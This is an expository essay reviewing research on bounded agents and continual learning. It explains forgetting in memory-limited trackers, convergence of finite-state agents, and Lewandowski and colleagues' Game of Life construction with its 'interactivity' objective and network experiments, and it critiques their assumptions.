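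Kumar and colleagues apply this to an agent that tracks a drifting quantity with one stored number. If the agent could store the number exactly, forgetting would be zero, because anyone could work out its previous guess from its new guess and the latest reading. With a cap on its memory, the agent has to round, which they model as random noise. Over most of the range, larger step sizes then increase forgetting and reduce implasticity. The best step size depends on how fast the quantity drifts. With the same noise in the readings as in the table, it is about 0.59 if the quantity keeps 90% of its value from one time step to the next and about 0.25 if it keeps 99%. The best step size doesn't depend on the cap, so an agent with less memory has to store a coarser guess but should adapt at the same speed.

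The cap is harder to apply to a real network because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, a network usually retains far less information from its data than its weights could hold. This means one can't determine the cap from the network's size.

### When a limited agent has settled

The tracker keeps changing its guess, but always by the same rule, so as an agent function it is just as fixed as an agent that guesses 0.5 every time. This makes it unclear what it means for a limited agent to settle.

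Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, treat an agent as a finite-state machine in a given environment and ask how few states a machine would need to reproduce the agent's behaviour from a given moment on. This number can fall over time but never rise. For example, a gambler may keep a record of several slot machines at first and then play the same one for ever, which takes only one state. An agent's behaviour has converged once the number can't fall any further.

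Abel and colleagues prove that every finite agent eventually converges, meaning that the number of states it needs stops changing. The agent that copies the latest target always needs one state for each guess, so it has converged from the start, even though its guess never stops switching. Convergence in this sense therefore doesn't mean that an agent has stopped adapting. The final number of states, which is 2 for the agent that copies and 200 for the one that counts, is more informative than whether an agent has converged.

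They also define convergence in performance, which depends on how much an agent's expected future reward can differ between two visits to the same internal state. The copying agent is in the state "last target was 0" both just after a switch and just before the next one. If early rewards count for more than later ones, its expected future reward differs between those two moments, and the difference never disappears. For the counting agent the difference is zero, because each of its states always occurs at the same point in the cycle.

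Kumar and colleagues describe another 2023 paper, in which Abel and others treat an agent as searching through a fixed set of policies and say it learns continually if it never settles on one. Whether an agent learns continually then depends on the chosen set. The tracker never settles if the set contains only constant guesses, but it has settled from the start if the set contains the rule "move a tenth of the way".

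### A world made of cells

In all these cases, a designer sets the limit by deciding how much the agent may store. The usual set-up also treats the agent and the environment as separate, so a designer can keep enlarging the agent until it is more complex than a given environment. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue that limits set by hand are somewhat arbitrary, hard to measure outside simple cases, and at odds with the progress made with larger models. They instead make the agent part of the environment, so that the limit follows from the agent's place inside it.

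The environment is an infinite collection of cells, each holding one of a few symbols, with all but finitely many cells blank. The rule that updates the cells must be able to run any algorithm, as a universal computer can. It must also be the same everywhere and local, meaning that a cell's next symbol depends only on that cell and a fixed set of neighbours.

Conway's Game of Life meets both conditions. It is an infinite square grid of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of the eight cells around it. Working out a cell's colour two steps ahead requires its own colour and those of the 24 cells around it.

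An agent in this environment is a finite group of cells. Some hold its input, some hold its output, and the rest hold its internal state. The same rule that updates every other cell also computes the agent's next state and output, so the agent has no processor of its own. One step of the agent may take several steps of the world. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the rest of the world can affect the internal state only through the input cells during those steps, the agent is a finite-state machine that observes part of a larger world.

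### Why such an agent is always limited

An agent made of a finite group of cells has finitely many states, because the cells have finitely many arrangements. The world around it is unbounded and can run any program, including programs that no finite-state machine can imitate. For example, no finite agent can report at every step whether it has seen more black than white so far, because the lead it would have to remember can grow without limit. A larger agent can follow more rules, but it still has finitely many states.

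Lewandowski and colleagues add that an agent's behaviour can't take more steps to repeat than the agent has states, but this is true only if its input doesn't change. The agent that copies the latest target has two states, yet its guesses repeat only every 200 steps because the target does.

The general result holds for any finite-state machine, wherever it runs. The construction adds a reason why the world is always larger than the agent. But an agent can be much smaller than its world without performing any worse, like the robot without memory in the corridor where the second reading repeats the first. Showing that an agent should keep adapting also requires specifying its goal.

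### Complex but predictable

The objective they propose, interactivity, uses algorithmic complexity. This is the length of the shortest program that prints a given sequence, written K. A thousand zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A thousand coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, because no program prints them that is much shorter than the list itself. The agent's behaviour is the record of its inputs and outputs, and

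interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

An agent that outputs only zeros scores about zero because its future is simple. One that outputs coin tosses also scores about zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. To score well, an agent has to have future behaviour that is complex on its own but simple to someone who has seen its past.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach lies between a fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, apart from constants. They conclude that an agent can always reach higher interactivity with more capacity.

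The proof of the upper limit assumes that the agent generates all of its behaviour, but the paper's definition of behaviour includes inputs, which come from the world. Suppose a lamp keeps repeating an irregular pattern of a million flashes. Once the full pattern has appeared, the next million flashes are complex on their own but easy to predict from the past. An agent that only watches the lamp then has an interactivity of about a million bits, even if it has only one state. The upper limit is guaranteed only for an agent whose inputs are its own outputs, which is the kind of agent tested in the paper.

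### Training an agent to outrun its predictions

No program can calculate algorithmic complexity in general. The learning algorithm therefore replaces it with prediction error. The agent has a policy, which chooses actions, and a predictor, which estimates a weighted sum of future behaviour. Interactivity becomes

sum of squared errors of a frozen predictor − sum of squared errors of a predictor that keeps learning

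The agent with one stored number illustrates this score if its guess is the predictor and the score covers the next ten steps. Suppose the guess is 0 and the behaviour switches to 1 and stays there. A frozen guess has a total squared error of 10, while a guess that moves a tenth of the way towards the behaviour at each step has a total of 4.6. The score is the difference, 5.4. If the behaviour stays at 0, both errors are zero and so is the score. If the behaviour is a fair coin toss at each step and the guess starts at 0.5, learning only adds noise, and the score is −0.07 on average. The score is therefore high when the behaviour changes in a way that the predictor did not predict but can learn.

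In the experiments, the agent observes nothing except its own last action, which is a list of 1,000 numbers. At each step the program does the following:

1. It uses the current policy to work out the next ten actions.
2. It measures the errors of a frozen copy of the predictor along this sequence.
3. It does the same with a copy that learns along the way.
4. It adjusts the policy to increase the difference.
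5. It takes one action with the adjusted policy and updates the real predictor once.

The program therefore adjusts the policy to make the frozen predictor do worse and the learning one do better. This takes a lot of computing, because the program has to calculate how a change in the policy would alter the way the predictor learns. The program also rescales each action to a fixed size, since otherwise the agent could raise its score just by using larger numbers.

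### Linear and nonlinear networks

Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of policy network. One had ReLU units, which are common in deep learning and output zero for any negative input. The other was a deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by one table of weights after another. The predictor was linear in both cases.

The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network sustained its interactivity. Its actions formed waves that gradually changed, so a fixed linear predictor could predict them for a short time, but predicting them for longer required continual learning. Making the linear network wider raised its interactivity slightly, while making it deeper raised it a great deal and made it fluctuate more.

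The experiment shows that a linear network with more weights can sustain more interactivity, even though the extra layers give it no new way to turn inputs into actions at any single moment. Multiplying by several tables in a row is the same as multiplying by one suitable table, so a four-layer network with wide enough layers can compute exactly the same actions from a given input as a one-layer network. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that more layers let the network change its overall table faster as it learns.

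The failure of the ReLU network is harder to interpret. No network had more than four layers, but the calculation runs through the policy once for each of the ten planned actions, so a four-layer policy behaves like a 40-layer network. Lewandowski and colleagues say that calculations this deep can become unstable, which may explain part of the difference. They also note that standard ways of tuning a learning algorithm may not suit an agent that never stops learning. The linear predictor may also have contributed, since a linear policy can easily produce waves that a linear predictor can learn. Giving both policies nonlinear predictors would test this, but Lewandowski and colleagues chose a linear predictor because it learns more stably.

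### Is the physical world like this?

Lewandowski and colleagues call the physical world a clear example of a world bigger than any agent, which is hard to dispute. But the physical world may not resemble their environment, since nobody knows whether it is infinite or made of separate cells. Their version of the Game of Life is also deterministic, though they say random transitions are possible.

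In the Game of Life, influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so even on an infinite grid, an agent that lives for 1,000 steps can be affected only by cells within 1,000 cells of it. This finite region can still be far too complex for the agent to represent.

Speed is a more serious problem. The case for using one universal computer to stand for all others rests on the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that each can simulate any other. But a simulation can be much slower than the original, and a limited agent often fails because it acts too late, like the chess program that loses on time. Lewandowski and colleagues mention that one step of the agent may take many steps of the world, which limits what the agent can observe and do, but their bound on interactivity accounts for the agent's capacity and not for how long it takes to act.

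The proof also assumes a cleaner boundary than real agents have, because it requires that the world affect the agent's internal state only through its input cells. In the Game of Life, a stray pattern that hits an agent from the side could scramble its memory, much as a surgeon could tamper with a person's brain. An agent has to be built so that this doesn't happen, and the theory doesn't cover cases where it does.

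In reply to some of this, Lewandowski and colleagues say they offer the Game of Life only as proof that such environments exist. They use the construction to describe limits an agent would face in any environment of this kind, and they don't propose to program an agent in it.

### Useful adaptation or mere change

They also prove that an agent seeking interactivity has a limited capacity and does worse if it stops learning. *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, which Lewandowski co-wrote, had proposed these two criteria for a simulated big world. For the version with prediction errors, half of the second result is true by definition, because a predictor that stops learning is identical to its frozen copy and the difference between their errors is zero. If only the policy stops changing, the predictor can eventually learn what the policy does, and the score falls.

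The same would be true of an agent in a small world. The tracker aims only to guess well and keeps adjusting because it is too small to store the target's cycle, whereas an agent that seeks interactivity keeps adjusting because its score rewards adjustment. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent with some other aim, such as selling a house or sorting mail, should never stop learning.

The score can also reward repeating the same behaviour. If an agent's behaviour switches between 0 and 1 every 100 steps and its predictor stores one number, each switch adds another 5.4 to the score, because the predictor retains nothing from the last one. A predictor that could count through the cycle would predict every switch, so the switches would add nothing. The agent with the worse memory therefore scores higher for the same behaviour. To match that score, the agent with the better memory would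 have to find behaviour it can't yet predict.

The original definition has the opposite weakness. An agent that stores 1,000 random bits and plays them back forever has an interactivity of about 1,000 bits, close to the most its memory allows, but it learns nothing. In the proof that agents do worse if they stop learning, such an agent has stopped only when its internal state no longer changes. The playback agent's state keeps changing because it has to track its place in the list, so by this standard it never stops learning. The version with prediction errors is stricter, because a capable predictor would learn the list and the score would drop to zero.

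Lewandowski and colleagues accept that the link between interactivity and adaptability is unproven, and they call it a thesis instead of a hypothesis because it is speculative and philosophical. They argue that an agent with low interactivity is either too simple to behave in many ways or too unpredictable to make much use of its past. This supports the view that adaptable agents need some interactivity, but not that more interactivity makes an agent more adaptable. They also consider the lack of an outside task an advantage, because nobody has to design a changing environment by hand and the task gets harder as the learning algorithm improves.

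They also speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any behaviour at or below that level, including whatever earns the most reward. One could test this by ranking learning algorithms by interactivity and then training each on a series of tasks, such as one Atari game after another. If the ranking predicted which algorithms kept learning well, interactivity would be a useful measure. The linear network would be a hard case, because it did best at predicting itself but can't compute many of the functions that a ReLU network can.
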